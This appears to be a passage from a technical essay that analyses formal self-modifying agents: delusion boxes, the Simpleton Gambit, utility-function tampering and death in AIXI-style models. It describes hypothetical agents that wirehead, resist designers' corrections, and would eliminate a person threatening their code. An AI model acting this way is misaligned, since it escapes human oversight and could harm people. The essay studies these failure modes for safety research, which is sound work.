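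Ring and Orseau say only that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box once worlds with a box hold more than half the weight. They do not derive a threshold like the reward-seeker's, but the same formula applies if r is the agent's hit rate without the box. By that formula, a majority is not always enough. For an agent with r = 0.9 that is 60% sure there is a box, using the box is worth 0.6 hits per step under the formula's pessimistic assumptions, while leaving it alone could be worth as much as 0.94.

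Those assumptions are usually too pessimistic for a predictor. If there is no box, the program the agent sends probably has no effect, and the agent predicts as well as it would have anyway. In that case it loses nothing by trying, so any chance that a box exists is reason enough to try, unless the agent already predicts perfectly.

The formula also treats the decision as final, although the agent can try the box once and stop if nothing happens. Suppose N steps remain and one trial is enough to show whether the box works. If there is a box, the agent gains N(1 − r) hits by trying it. If there is none, it loses at most one hit. A trial is then worthwhile when

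P > 1/(1 + N(1 − r)).

With N = 1, this is the same as Ring and Orseau's threshold. A longer horizon lowers it sharply:

| Hit rate without the box | Probability needed for a final decision | Probability needed for a trial with 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% |

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored, but on these figures an agent would choose to look for a box if it often predicted wrongly, though not if its record were perfect.

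Researchers have since studied similar conditions for reward-seeking systems that grade themselves. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) formalise when an agent that sees only part of its environment's state does strictly better by controlling its reward channel than by working on the task. They then test their predictions on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

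### Why the box blinds this agent

The term "wireheading" in Africa and Ting's title comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says the delusion box is a precise analogy to this experiment for reward-seeking agents. Other agents have no reward signal, so he considers the box only a natural extension of the idea for them.

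The extension leaves out an important difference, which is that a reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace only the reward in its observation with 1 and pass on the rest. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike a drug user, can still reason and receive information from the world.

The prediction-seeking agent cannot do this, because its score depends on the whole observation. To be certain of a hit, it must be certain to receive the observation it predicted. It worked out that prediction from its history and its action, so the observation tells it nothing new. If it lets in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, it can expect to lose half a hit. Under the log score, its loss at each step equals the number of bits of information it receives, so it can get a perfect score only by receiving no information.

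The agent might not need to blind itself if accuracy were defined differently. If the designer scored only its predictions of one instrument's readings, the agent could hold those readings constant and leave its other observations alone. Like the reward-seeker, it would then have a meaningless score but could still observe the world well.

Blinding the agent does not break its predictor, because the box does not change the agent's code. The agent chooses a new program for the box at every step, so it could see again by telling the box to pass everything on. It would still have everything it knew about the world before it used the box, and a record of what it had done since. Each remaining candidate program could use that record to work out the present state of the world. An agent with a ruined predictor could not forecast well even if its sensors worked normally.

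Blindness does change how the agent behaves towards the world. The agent still sends an action aᵉ to the inner environment at every step, but once it is sure of the box, that action no longer affects its score. All such actions are then equally good, and Ring and Orseau's agents break ties alphabetically, so the agent might keep repeating the first action in the list, whatever harm it did. It would also fail to notice threats to its own code, though these can hurt it only if something can change that code.

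### Why requiring a proof does not help

One way to make a self-modifying agent safer is to let it change itself only after proving that the change is good. The best-known design of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies similar agents, which approve a self-modification only if they can prove that it is, in a certain sense, safe. Ring and Orseau state in a footnote to Statement 1 that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. They do not explain why, but there are two reasons, and both also apply to the prediction-seeking agent.

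First, using the box is an ordinary action, not a self-modification. It leaves the agent's code unchanged, so a rule about changes to the code does not apply.

Second, a stricter rule that required a proof before every action would not stop the agent either, because what it has to prove depends on its utility function. Suppose the agent must prove that an action will lead to at least as many correct predictions as any alternative. If it knows that the box works, it can easily prove this about using the box, because the box outputs 0, the agent predicts 0, and no action can do better than a correct prediction at every step. Proving the same about watching an unfamiliar world would be much harder, and in most worlds the claim would be false.

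A proof requirement can keep the agent out of the box only if the statement to be proved is about the inner environment, for instance that the agent's forecasts match what the world produced before the box altered it. The designer would then have to define utility by the state of the world instead of the agent's observations, as Hibbard proposes with his model-based utility functions.

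## If the agent can rewrite its own code

An agent that uses the delusion box doesn't change its own code. In their companion paper, "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents" (2011), Orseau and Ring leave out the box and let agents choose new code for themselves at every step. The agents have no reason to damage themselves when only they have access to their code, but most become willing to destroy their own intelligence if the environment can read it too.

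### How the agent picks its next program

Orseau and Ring split the agent into two parts. One is its code, a text of limited length. The other is an executor, an imaginary machine that can finish any computation instantly, even an infinite one. At each step, the executor runs the code on the history, and the code outputs an action a for the world and the code c that the executor will run next. To stay the same, an agent outputs a copy of its current code.

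Equation 3 assumed that the same agent would make all the later choices. An agent that can change its code must instead work out what its successor would do:

(4) vₜ(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) [w(t, |h′|) u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))], where h′ = hao

Here c(h′) is what the new code would output after the history h′. The present agent uses its own current ρ, u and w to evaluate the results of the new code's choices.

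Orseau and Ring argue that this agent is optimal by its own criteria. If a better program exists and is short enough to be a candidate, the agent will consider it and see that it is better. The agent doesn't have to adopt the program, because it can simulate it and take the same actions. Switching to a cruder program would gain the agent nothing, since it can imitate that program too. Switching would also be risky, because the agent is never certain which world it is in, and the cruder program would do badly in some of the worlds that remain possible.

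This argument depends on the agent losing nothing by imitating a simpleton instead of becoming one. If the environment receives only the agent's actions, an agent that acts like a simpleton gets everything a simpleton would get. If the environment can also read the agent's code, it can respond differently to an imitator and a real simpleton.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring imagine that a trusted scientist offers you an operation. It would make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, but as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that it would go wrong. In the formal version, the operation turns the agent into a "simpleton", a program that takes action 0 at every step and always outputs itself as the next code. The offer is represented by a possible world, q_A, in which the agent gets very high utility only if it has become the simpleton.

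The reward-seeking agent accepts if it thinks the offer likely enough, with the same threshold of 1/(2 − r) as for the delusion box. For some goals, the goal-seeking agent accepts after it has run out of likely ways to reach its goal with its code intact. The knowledge-seeking agent accepts if becoming a simpleton is the only way left to see anything informative. Nobody can make the offer to a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code, because accepting would reduce its utility to zero.

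For the prediction-seeking agent, q_A is a world that becomes easy to predict if the agent turns itself into a simpleton and is highly complex otherwise. The fully informed agent accepts at once. It knows that the offer is real, and its score still depends on the predictions of ρ, which would otherwise make many mistakes. For the learning agent Orseau and Ring reach no verdict. They write that it is "not clear" whether it would accept, and give two reasons for doubt:

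1. The agent will converge to optimal prediction without modifying itself, after a limited number of mistakes.
2. To be confident that the offer is real, the agent must know its world well, so it may already predict accurately enough.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with their own argument about the delusion box, where they claimed that an agent can become sure it has a box long before it has learned the rest of its world. An agent could likewise become sure of the gambit early, while it still had many errors ahead of it. But their case is stronger here because the agent can't try being a simpleton for a step, as it can try the box, so nothing it sees before accepting directly tests what would happen afterwards. If two possible worlds are identical up to that point and differ only in whether the offer is real, their relative weight stays the same however long the agent waits. Its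 confidence has to come from its prior and from indirect evidence, such as what happened to other agents that accepted.

The gambit also breaks the usual measure of a learning agent's success, which compares its choices with those of a fully informed agent given the same history. If the learner has become a simpleton, the history includes that change, so the informed agent is a simpleton too. Both take action 0 forever, and the learner appears to make no mistakes. Orseau and Ring found no fully satisfactory replacement, so they settle for an informal standard that compares the modified agent with an informed one that has taken the same actions but kept its code.

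### What the offer is worth to a predictor

Suppose each observation is a digit from 0 to 9, and the agent has to keep adjusting an instrument to make the digits predictable. By doing so it expects 80 hits in the next 100 steps. If it becomes a simpleton and the offer is real, it will see nothing but 0s and score 100. If the offer is false, nobody adjusts the instrument any more, the digits become random, and the expected score is 10. With P as the probability that the offer is real, the agent accepts if

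100P + 10(1 − P) > 80, which simplifies to P > 7/9, or about 78%.

In this example the errors never run out, so the threshold is the same over 1,000 steps or a million. Orseau and Ring's first reason concerns a different kind of world, a deterministic one that the agent will eventually learn. Suppose an intact agent expects 500 more errors in total, all of them within the next 1,000 steps, and a simpleton would again be right 10% of the time if the offer were false:

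| Steps that count | Expected hits if it declines | Probability needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,500 | 99.94% |

The agent can gain at most 500 hits by accepting, while the loss from a false offer grows with every step, so a learning agent with a long horizon in a learnable world will almost always refuse. This adds some numbers to Orseau and Ring's doubt. An agent with a short horizon, or one whose world stays noisy, may well accept.

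An agent that already has a working delusion box is even harder to persuade. If it expects 99.9 hits in 100 from the box and would drop to 10 if the offer were false, it has to be about 99.9% sure the offer is true before it accepts, so being able to blind itself gives it less reason to damage its code.

### No way back

LessWrong's short wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximiser would accept the gambit, but that one that accepted by mistake would do very badly because it could no longer act. That danger accounts for most of the 78% threshold.

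Suppose the agent could get its old code back, and one step as a simpleton were enough to expose a false offer. If it tried a false offer, it would expect 0.1 hits on that step and 0.8 on each of the other 99, or 79.3 in all, which is 0.7 fewer than if it had refused. It would therefore accept if P were above about 3%, compared with 78% when it can't go back.

If the offer stays open, the agent can also wait. Suppose it can learn within ten steps whether the offer is real, perhaps by watching another agent that has accepted. It would score about 8 hits while it waited, then accept a real offer and get 90 more, or decline a false one and get 72 more. Waiting gives 80 + 18P expected hits and accepting now gives 10 + 90P, so the agent should accept immediately only if P is above 97%.

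The agent's recursion accounts for this without a special rule for caution, because Equation 4 includes the value of the better choices an intact successor could make after seeing more. A simpleton makes the same choice whatever it sees. But this caution depends on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities. An agent that is wrongly 99% sure that an offer is good will accept it and never be able to correct the mistake.

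### The simpleton's score under each predictor

In the digit example it made no difference whether the designer scored the fixed predictor or the current one, provided that the simpleton's code contained the constant forecast "0". Both get 100 if the offer is real, and both get about 10 on random digits. Other streams separate them:

| What the simpleton observes | Hits in 100, fixed predictor | Hits in 100, current predictor that always outputs 0 |
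|---|---|---|
| 0 at every step | 100 | 100 |
| 7 at every step | nearly 100 | 0 |
| The digits 0 to 9 in order, over and over | nearly 100 | 10 |
| Random digits | about 10 | about 10 |

The fixed predictor keeps learning after the agent can no longer use what the predictor learns. The agent risks only its control over the world. If the agent believed it would see the digits in order even if the offer were false, it would expect nearly 100 hits either way and would accept the offer, however unlikely it was to be genuine.

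An agent that counts the hits of whichever predictor it has at the time also risks losing its predictor if it accepts the offer. If a real offer would bring a stream of 7s and the simpleton always predicts 0, accepting is worth at most 10 hits, so the agent will never accept. It would also refuse to become Orseau and Ring's original simpleton, which makes no forecasts. To tempt this agent, the scientist would have to let it install a simpleton that always predicts 7. The acceptance threshold would then be 78% again, since that simpleton would also get about 10 hits if the digits were random.

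So the fixed predictor gives the agent a standard it can't tamper with, but it can also make the agent more willing to ruin its own code. Neither way of scoring makes the agent refuse every offer.

### Three ways to value a future self

Orseau and Ring's agent foresees what its successor will do and judges the results by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues compared this way of valuing the future with two others. In their model, an agent's action includes both something it does in the world and a change to itself. The change can install a new policy, which is a rule from histories to actions, or a new utility function. For the history h′ that follows the action, the three values are:

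(5) Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(h′) + γ V(h′; π)]

(6) Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′; π)]

(7) Realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′; π′)]

E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. The agent's present utility function and policy are u and π, and u′ and π′ are the ones its action installs. V(h′; π) is the value of everything after h′ if later actions follow π, calculated with the same formula. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that changing its code won't change how it chooses. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that its modified self will make the later choices.

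Consider an agent that watches one of two coins at each step, and whose score comes from the fixed predictor. It knows that the first coin lands heads 70% of the time and that the second is fair. It can leave itself alone, set its scorer to "always correct", or swap in a worse predictor that has the two coins mixed up and never learns better. This is roughly how many hits in 100 flips each agent would expect, if all flips counted equally:

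| Change | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Scorer set to "always correct" | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Worse predictor | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The realistic column also gives the score each successor would actually get by the original standard. A successor whose scorer always awards a point has no preference between the coins, and it gets 60 hits if it picks at random. A successor that has the coins mixed up watches the fair one and gets 50.

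The hedonistic agent gives itself the perfect scorer, in line with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. With discounting, that scorer has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum for any future. They add that the result also holds for a hedonistic agent that foresees its successor's actions. Their example is a chess program that plays through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a command. In the worst case they describe, such an agent's only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving its perfect score.

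The ignorant agent values the three options equally. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the ignorant value function gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at one step. This agent has no reason to ruin its predictor, but it might do so by accident, since it could break the tie in favour of any option. The hedonistic agent has this weakness too, because replacing the predictor doesn't change its scorer.

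Only the realistic agent rejects both changes. The theorem that covers it has a short proof:

1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers installing a successor that would make a worse choice after some observation.
2. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so it expects that the bad choice might really happen.
3. It includes the successor's choices in its calculation, so installing this successor has a strictly lower value than keeping its present policy.
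4. An agent that acts optimally will not choose the lower value. Any successor it does install will therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own changes.

Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this holds even for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, no matter how the agent chooses between equally good actions. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach by following its policy, so a successor may be useless in situations it never encounters.

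### Replacing only the predictor

An agent whose score comes from its current predictor changes its utility function whenever it replaces that predictor. It is in effect hedonistic, because it can choose its own utility function, though only from those of the form "correct if this new rule predicted what happened".

The scoring rule determines how dangerous that restricted choice is. If the swap doesn't affect what the agent observes, choosing a new predictor is the same problem as choosing which forecast to announce. An agent with the linear score would therefore replace an accurate predictor with an overconfident one, and an agent that counts hits could stop tracking its own uncertainty without lowering its score. Under a strictly proper rule such as the log score, either change would lower the agent's expected score in this case, so it would keep the accurate predictor.

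This protection fails when replacing the predictor also changes the observations. If the world reads the agent's code and sends only 0s to any agent whose predictor always outputs 0, an agent that installs that predictor will get a perfect log score.

The agent also uses its predictor to plan. In Orseau and Ring's model, it can't expect to gain by planning with different beliefs as long as the world doesn't react to its code, because it would judge any new plans by its current beliefs, and its current plans are already the best under those beliefs. For the same reason, an ideal agent won't adopt a better-informed predictor just because one is available. It has to see evidence first, and its existing rule would have learned from that evidence anyway. A real system, however, may have good evidence that a larger model forecasts better than its own, but no way to work out the larger model's forecasts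 itself.

A real system whose score came from the fixed predictor might adopt the larger model for planning but keep its old rule for scoring. Like Orseau and Ring's fully informed agent, it would then use its better knowledge to find situations where the old rule happened to be right.

### Changes that the present goal favours

The theorem on realistic agents doesn't cover the Simpleton Gambit. Most of Orseau and Ring's agents accept the gambit's offer, which ruins them, even though Everitt and colleagues describe Orseau and Ring's value function as equivalent to their own realistic one. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about future observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, which Everitt and colleagues call reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The gambit violates this assumption because its environment reads the agent's code and reacts to it.

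Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent will not replace its present goal with an easier one. A prediction-seeking agent with a realistic value function will leave its scorer alone, because a successor with a corrupted scorer would make fewer correct predictions. But if a simpleton would make more correct predictions than the intact agent, the agent will become a simpleton to serve the same goal. Judging the future by present goals also doesn't stop the agent from altering its inputs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that would not rewrite its utility function but might still tamper with the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning.

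"Harmless" in the theorem means harmless by the agent's own utility function, so a harmless change can still end its learning. In the earlier example with the button and the lamp, the agent considers only two worlds and never presses the button. A simpleton that always waits would also collect every point, so turning into one counts as harmless. The ideal agent has a reason to stay intact only because its prior gives some weight to worlds that might surprise it. That reason can be small, as when an agent with a delusion box thinks there is a 1% chance that the box will fail in the next 100 steps, on average about halfway through. After a failure, an intact agent would be right 80% of the time and a simpleton 10%. Keeping its intelligence therefore adds 0.01 × 50 × 0.7 = 0.35 expected correct predictions. If running the full code lowered the agent's expected score by more than that, the agent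 would give up the code.

Everitt and colleagues list exploration among the problems their theorem leaves unsolved. Designers often make agents try random actions so that they don't get stuck with a wrong model of the world, but random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Suppose a designer makes the agent with the lamp press the button at random on one step in ten. The first press lowers its expected total by a third of a hit, and after that it knows which world it is in and makes no more errors. It expects about 99.67 hits in 100 steps with the rule and 100 without it. If it could edit its code, it would delete the rule and never find out what the button does.

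They also warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. For example, a designer who started with the hit count might later prefer the log score. An agent with a log score would sometimes give up hits to get better probabilities, as the earlier example of the coin-reading instrument showed. An agent that counts hits would foresee its successor doing this and object to the change. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

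### When the agent can't check its successor exactly

All these results assume that the agent can work out exactly what each change would do. Orseau and Ring's executor does this by brute force. A real agent would have to reason about its successor's code, and Fallenstein and Soares describe why this is hard for agents that need a proof before they change themselves. A system with too much power to reason about itself easily becomes inconsistent and may then approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little may be unable to approve obviously good ones.

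Small errors can also add up. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies agents with limited rationality, and simple arithmetic shows why they might differ from ideal ones. Suppose an agent can't detect a change that reduces its hits by a thousandth. If each version accepts one such change, only about 37% of the original hits remain after a thousand versions. An ideal agent would have rejected the first change. The limited agent would detect the decline long before the thousandth version if it scored each new version against the original instead of the previous one.

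That check works only if the original scorer still exists. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) examines systems that can edit the part of themselves that judges. Perrier points out that existing designs for self-improvement keep some part fixed. The Gödel machine has a fixed background against which it proves that a change is beneficial. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and tests the results on benchmarks, keep the benchmarks fixed.

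Perrier treats updating the system and telling its states apart as two operations, and asks whether their order matters. If it does, any description of itself that the system builds from those distinctions will generally change with the update too, unless the effects cancel. The agent with the two coins is a simple example where order matters. Setting its scorer to "always correct" is worth 60 hits if scored before the change and 100 if scored after. Perrier's analysis is abstract and has no utility function, so it can't be used to predict which edits an agent would choose. It is still relevant to the choice between the two predictors, because updates don't change the fixed predictor, while an agent with only its current predictor has no earlier standard by which to notice that it has got worse.

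## If the world can damage the agent's code

In the Simpleton Gambit, the environment can read the agent's code but not alter it, so the agent becomes a simpleton only if it accepts the offer. Ring and Orseau's "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" instead lets the environment overwrite the agent's code at any step, and also gives the agent a delusion box. A prediction-seeking agent may then have a reason to protect its code, but doing so may require information it would otherwise avoid.

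### The fully modifiable agent

Ring and Orseau call an agent of this kind fully modifiable. Its code sits inside the inner environment, although an external executor still runs it instantly. A single step goes like this:

1. The executor runs the current code on the history. The result is an action with three parts, ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩: a program for the delusion box, an action in the world, and the code the agent proposes to run next.
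2. The inner environment receives aᵉ and c′. It produces an ordinary output, o′, and the code that will really run next, c, which may differ from c′.
3. The box runs d on o′ and gets o″. It doesn't alter c.
4. The agent receives the observation ⟨o″, c⟩ and adds it to the history.

The value of an action is now:

(8) vₜ(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) [w(t, |h′|) u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))], where o = ⟨o″, c⟩ and h′ = hao

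Equation 8 is almost the same as Equation 4, except that c is now part of the observation instead of the agent's action. The agent therefore has to estimate what the world will do to its code. If it expects a 95% chance that the world will install the proposed code and a 5% chance that it will install a simpleton, it averages the values of those two futures using those weights.

The world still cannot modify the executor. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this last protection by letting the environment compute the agent. One of its examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a block of cells and scores a point for each step in which a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the agent has to find ways to avoid them.

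Orseau and Ring add that the utility function need not appear anywhere in the agent's code. The fixed predictor can likewise be a standard that isn't written in the code. Damage to the code would then leave the standard unchanged, though it could stop the agent from acting on it.

### The survival agent

The agent in the cellular automaton is a version of Ring and Orseau's survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its current code is identical to its original code and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon as the prediction-seeking agent. Any change to its code would score 0, even one that made it faster or more accurate, so this agent resists upgrades as well as damage. A prediction-seeking agent would welcome an upgrade that it expected to bring more correct predictions.

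Ring and Orseau use the survival agent as a standard of comparison. Their Statement 6 says that, under certain conditions, a fully informed reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like a survival agent. They assume that the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton that makes the box output 0 forever. They also assume that the agent can replace its reward and still receive all the information from the inner environment. The argument then has two steps:

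1. An intact agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step, while a simpleton always gets 0.
2. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function.

The designers' original choice of reward no longer affects the agent's behaviour. Ring and Orseau think the result holds more generally and expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way, but their argument covers only the informed agent in this special case.

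### Why the informed agent guards its code

The prediction-seeking agent has a different simpleton, which makes the box pass on the inner environment's output unchanged. The agent either remains itself and can feed itself predictable inputs, or becomes this simpleton and receives raw inputs. If the world is very complex, the raw inputs cause many prediction errors, and its utility stays low for a long time.

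At every step, the fully informed agent therefore blinds itself by programming the box to output something predictable, and chooses aᵉ to keep its code safe. It doesn't need to watch for threats, because it already knows the true environment and can work out when each one will arrive. Its actions in the world now affect its score, which they didn't when nothing could alter its code.

Ring and Orseau say that this agent and the survival agent "behave similarly", which is a weaker claim than Statement 6. The two utility functions can't be identical, because ρ will predict some of the simpleton's raw inputs correctly. This wouldn't affect behavior if ρ were always right about 10% of them, for example. Each step with intact code would then give 0.9 more hits than a step without it, so both agents would want as many intact steps as possible. But ρ keeps learning from the raw inputs, so the difference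 shrinks over time if the world is learnable.

The result also depends on which simpleton the agent would become. If it became the one from Statement 6, whose box outputs 0 forever, the fixed predictor would soon be right at every step. Losing its code would then cause the agent almost no loss, so it would have little reason to protect it. An agent scored by its current predictor would still have a strong reason to protect its code, because neither simpleton makes any forecasts.

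### The cruel dilemma

A learning agent doesn't know in advance where the threats are. It can find out only by letting the world's output through the box, and it will mispredict some of what it sees. This is the "cruel dilemma" mentioned earlier. If the box blocks that output, the agent can still see its current code, which is part of each observation. It can then tell that it is still intact, but it can't see threats coming.

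Neither the survival agent nor the reward-seeking agent has this problem. The survival agent loses no points by being surprised, so Ring and Orseau expect it to avoid the box, except in worlds that damage agents for not using it. The reward-seeking agent needs to replace only its reward.

Ring and Orseau give no figures, but a small example shows how the agent would weigh the two sides. Suppose one look at the world answers 40 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. The agent will guess about half of them wrongly, so the look costs 20 errors. Suppose also that losing its code would cost it 1,000 future hits. A look is worthwhile if

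1,000 × (reduction in the chance of losing the code) > 20,

which means that it must lower the chance by more than 2 percentage points. If it lowers the risk from 5% to 2%, it saves 30 expected hits for a cost of 20. If it lowers the risk only from 5% to 4%, it saves 10, and the agent does better by staying blind. When the total risk is below 2%, no look is worthwhile, however much it would reveal.

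Ring and Orseau note that looking can also be dangerous in itself. If leaving the box open adds half a percentage point to the risk, the information has to lower the risk by more than 2.5 points. The information must also change what the agent does, because learning about a threat it can't avoid adds 20 errors and prevents none.

The break-even point depends on how much the agent would lose if the world damaged its code, which in turn depends on the kind of world and on whose predictions count. The next table uses a horizon of 10,000 steps and compares a simpleton that receives raw inputs with an agent that always predicts correctly with the help of the box. The noisy world is the earlier two-dice world, where at least a third of predictions fail.

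| World and scoring | Hits lost with the code | Reduction in risk that pays for a look |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic world, fixed predictor, at most 1,000 errors | up to 1,000 | at least 2 points |
| Two dice, fixed predictor | about 3,300 | 0.6 points |
| Any world, current predictor, simpleton makes no forecasts | 10,000 | 0.2 points |

An agent scored by its current predictor therefore has the most reason to watch for threats, while one scored by a fixed predictor in a deterministic world may have very little.

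Ring and Orseau suggest a way to ease a similar conflict for the goal-seeking agent, which also has to replace its observations when it uses the box. It could first reach a safe state in the inner environment, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, and then use the box for as long as it needs. A prediction-seeking agent could do the same, so it may now have a reason to learn about the world before it uses the box, which it didn't have when its code was safe.

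Because looking causes errors, the agent would also prefer eliminating a threat, which could be a person with access to its code, to checking on it regularly. If each look causes 20 errors and protects the agent for only 100 steps, it needs 100 looks to get through 10,000 steps and makes 2,000 errors. In the deterministic world, that is more than it could make by never looking. If it can remove the threat for good, it makes the 20 errors only once.

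### Why a survival agent stops exploring

Even an agent that isn't penalized for being surprised can stop learning. Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 5 that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, the agent can take action 1, which leaves its code alone, or action 0, which deletes the code for one step and restores it on the next. Since a missing program scores 0, the deletion works like a penalty. Once the agent thinks this world is likely enough, it never tries action 0 again.

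To see why, suppose that action 0 might instead be harmless and lead to a shelter that preserves the code for four extra steps on average. Let P be the probability that it is harmless. Trying it gains 4P steps and loses 1 − P, so it is worthwhile only if P is above 1/5. Each deletion lowers P, and once P falls below 1/5, the agent switches to action 1 for good. Action 1 has the same result whether action 0 is harmful or harmless, so the agent never updates P again, even if action 0 later becomes safe.

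Ring and Orseau take their proof method from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI, which has the same weakness. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to correctly predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it does not take.

Statement 5 is about the survival agent and doesn't automatically apply to one that seeks accurate predictions. In Ring and Orseau's example, the world outputs 0 whichever action the agent takes, and the deletion is predictable too. If the agent were scored by a fixed predictor, that predictor would soon get every observation right, so the agent would lose no correct predictions when its code was deleted for a step. An agent scored by its current predictor would lose one, because a deleted program can't predict anything, so it would have the same reason as the survival agent to avoid action 0.

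A prediction-seeking agent can therefore stop learning by avoiding actions that might endanger its code, as well as by blocking its inputs. An agent that avoids such actions may still observe the world accurately, but it sees only the results of actions it considers safe.

### Death as missing probability

In Ring and Orseau's examples, the agent keeps receiving inputs after it loses its code, but the inputs could also stop. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops the idea that when the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1, the shortfall is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. If they add up to 0.97, the agent estimates a 3% chance that no observation will arrive. The agent can't choose another action without an observation, so the interaction would end.

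They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a permanent "death state" where every reward is 0. The value of death therefore follows from the equations and doesn't have to be programmed separately.

An agent can't learn from its own death, but each time it survives a step that might have killed it, it gives less weight to dangerous worlds relative to safe ones. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it follows, even if the real danger stays the same.

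Their theorem is about inputs that stop, but the same selection effect applies to permanent damage, since an agent that is still making decisions has never seen its code destroyed for good. Suppose a blind prediction-seeking agent gives equal weight to a safe world and a risky one where it has a 1% chance of losing its code at each step. As before, losing its code would mean 1,000 fewer hits. Looking once would mean 20 fewer hits but would prevent any damage in the next ten steps.

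| Steps survived | Probability that the world is risky | Chance of damage in the next ten steps | Expected hits saved by a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.8% | 48 |
| 100 | 27% | 2.6% | 26 |
| 200 | 12% | 1.1% | 11 |

At the start, the agent gains more than twice as much from looking as it loses. After 200 steps of good luck, looking is no longer worthwhile, although the danger in the risky world hasn't changed.

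This growing confidence covers only the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues describe a world in which one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether jumping would kill it. They say that AIXI therefore learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. The survival agent is in the same position with action 0.

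### Counting hits or counting errors

Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because every future gains or loses the same amount. Martin and colleagues show that this isn't true when the agent can die. The constant changes the reward for every step the agent lives through, but the value of death stays at 0. They prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't 0 avoids any action that means certain immediate death. They also prove that the same agent takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative.

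Martin and colleagues don't discuss prediction, but their result matters for how a designer scores it. A designer could give 1 for each hit and 0 for each error, or 0 for each hit and −1 for each error. The second score is always the first minus 1, so the two rules seem to reward accuracy equally. The table shows what each future is worth over 100 steps, with a fixed predictor:

| What happens over the next 100 steps | Counting hits | Counting errors |
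|---|---|---|
| The agent watches the world and is right 90% of the time | +90 | −10 |
| The agent uses the delusion box and is always right | +100 | 0 |
| The agent becomes a simpleton, and the predictor is right 10% of the time | +10 | −90 |
| The inputs stop | 0 | 0 |

Counting errors instead of hits lowers the value by 100 in the first three rows and changes nothing in the last. An agent that counts hits and is right 90% of the time will protect itself from death, because living is worth 90 points more than dying. If it counts errors, living is worth 10 points less than dying, and it will end its inputs if it can. The log score has the same effect, because it is never above zero. An agent watching a coin that lands heads 70% of the time expects about −88 bits over 100 flips, so it too would score higher by dying.

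The sign of the score doesn't affect how the agent compares being intact with being a simpleton, since the inputs continue in both cases. An agent that counts errors would therefore resist damage that exposed it to the raw world, but it would rather end its inputs altogether than keep predicting that world with 90% accuracy.

Subtracting a baseline can have the same effect. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.8 from the hit count at each step, so the agent scores above zero only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Suppose also that it will be right half the time for the first 100 steps, while it learns, and 95% of the time after that. The first 100 steps then total −30 and the next 900 total +135. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps therefore has a reason to survive, but one with a horizon of 100 would choose to die before it had learned anything.

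A designer can avoid this by giving death an explicit value. Martin and colleagues point out that the value stays at 0 unless someone adds a death state to the agent's model and sets its reward. If each step after death counts as an error, death is worth −100 over 100 steps, and the agent ranks the four futures in the table as it would if it counted hits.

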